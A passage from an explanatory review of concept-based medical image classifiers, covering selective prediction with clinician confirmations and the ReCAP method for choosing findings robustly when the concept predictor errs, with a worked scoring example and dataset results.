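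The method's practical benefit comes largely from those confirmations. On melanoma images from Derm7pt, with τ at 0.05 and confirmations allowed for up to 20 per cent of cases, the model decided 52.9 per cent of cases, compared with 4.3 per cent without confirmation. These percentages are consistent with 37 and 3 cases out of 70, so they are imprecise. On photographs of flycatchers, with the same threshold and limit, coverage was 84.6 per cent when the concepts to confirm were chosen by gain and 63.5 per cent when they were chosen at random. The confirmed values were again the recorded labels.

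Joren and colleagues warn that abstaining can increase differences between groups of patients. For example, a model might be less certain about redness on dark skin and so ask the dermatologist to confirm it more often, but the dermatologist may find the redness hard to see for the same reason.

### Allowing for wrong and missing findings

*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a system that allows for some of the answers it receives being wrong. It gathers findings one at a time until it has enough for a diagnosis, and each answer can be "present", "absent" or an abstention. But the answers come from the model's own concept predictor, and no person intervenes in the paper's tests, so the method accounts for the predictor's errors rather than a clinician's.

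ReCAP chooses the finding that best separates cases with different diagnoses. To do this, it learns from training data which answers the predictor tends to give and which diagnoses go with them. It does not assume that an answer of "present" means that the finding is really there. For each remaining finding, it computes

score = Σ p(answer)³ × G(answer)

and picks the lowest. G is the doubt about the diagnosis that would remain after that answer, calculated as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the diagnoses. The probability is cubed because one factor is the chance of getting the answer and the other two are the chance that a random pair of cases would both be consistent with it.

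Suppose melanoma and a harmless mole are equally likely. One finding is present half the time, and the chance of melanoma is 90 per cent when it is present and 10 per cent when it is absent. G is 0.18 in both cases, so the score is 2 × 0.5³ × 0.18 = 0.045. A second finding is equally informative, but the predictor abstains on it half the time, which leaves the two diagnoses equally likely. Its score is higher, at 0.068, so ReCAP selects the first finding. ReCAP stops once the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis is small enough, and then removes findings that did not affect the diagnosis.

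Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tested ReCAP on five medical datasets, including knee X-rays and images of moles. With ReCAP, 9.6 per cent of the correct diagnoses were based on at least one wrong finding, compared with 27.1 per cent with the strongest competing method. Diagnostic accuracy was also slightly higher with ReCAP, at 85.8 per cent compared with 83.8.

Much of this improvement comes from using fewer findings, an average of 2.0 instead of 4.7. If errors were independent, the figures would imply that about 6.5 per cent of the competing method's findings were wrong, and 5 per cent of ReCAP's. In a simulation where the predictor misread every concept equally often, explanations of the same length were about equally reliable whichever method chose the findings. But on a set of blood-cell images, ReCAP's explanations were more reliable than its competitors' at the same length, so it can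 also avoid findings that the predictor tends to get wrong.

A short explanation could help a clinician who has no time to review 28 concepts, but it also leaves out findings that might have led her to question the diagnosis. The researchers name validation with clinicians as a next step.

The same approach could in principle use a clinician's answers instead of the predictor's, with "cannot assess" as the abstention. ReCAP would then learn what it usually means when this clinician reports streaks, including how often she is mistaken. Like learning to defer, it would need a large set of her recorded answers. It would also have to drop the assumption that the same question about the same image always gets the same answer. That holds for a network's stored outputs, but even the trained readers of children's chest X-rays changed their answer about consolidation in 9 per cent of images when they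 looked again.
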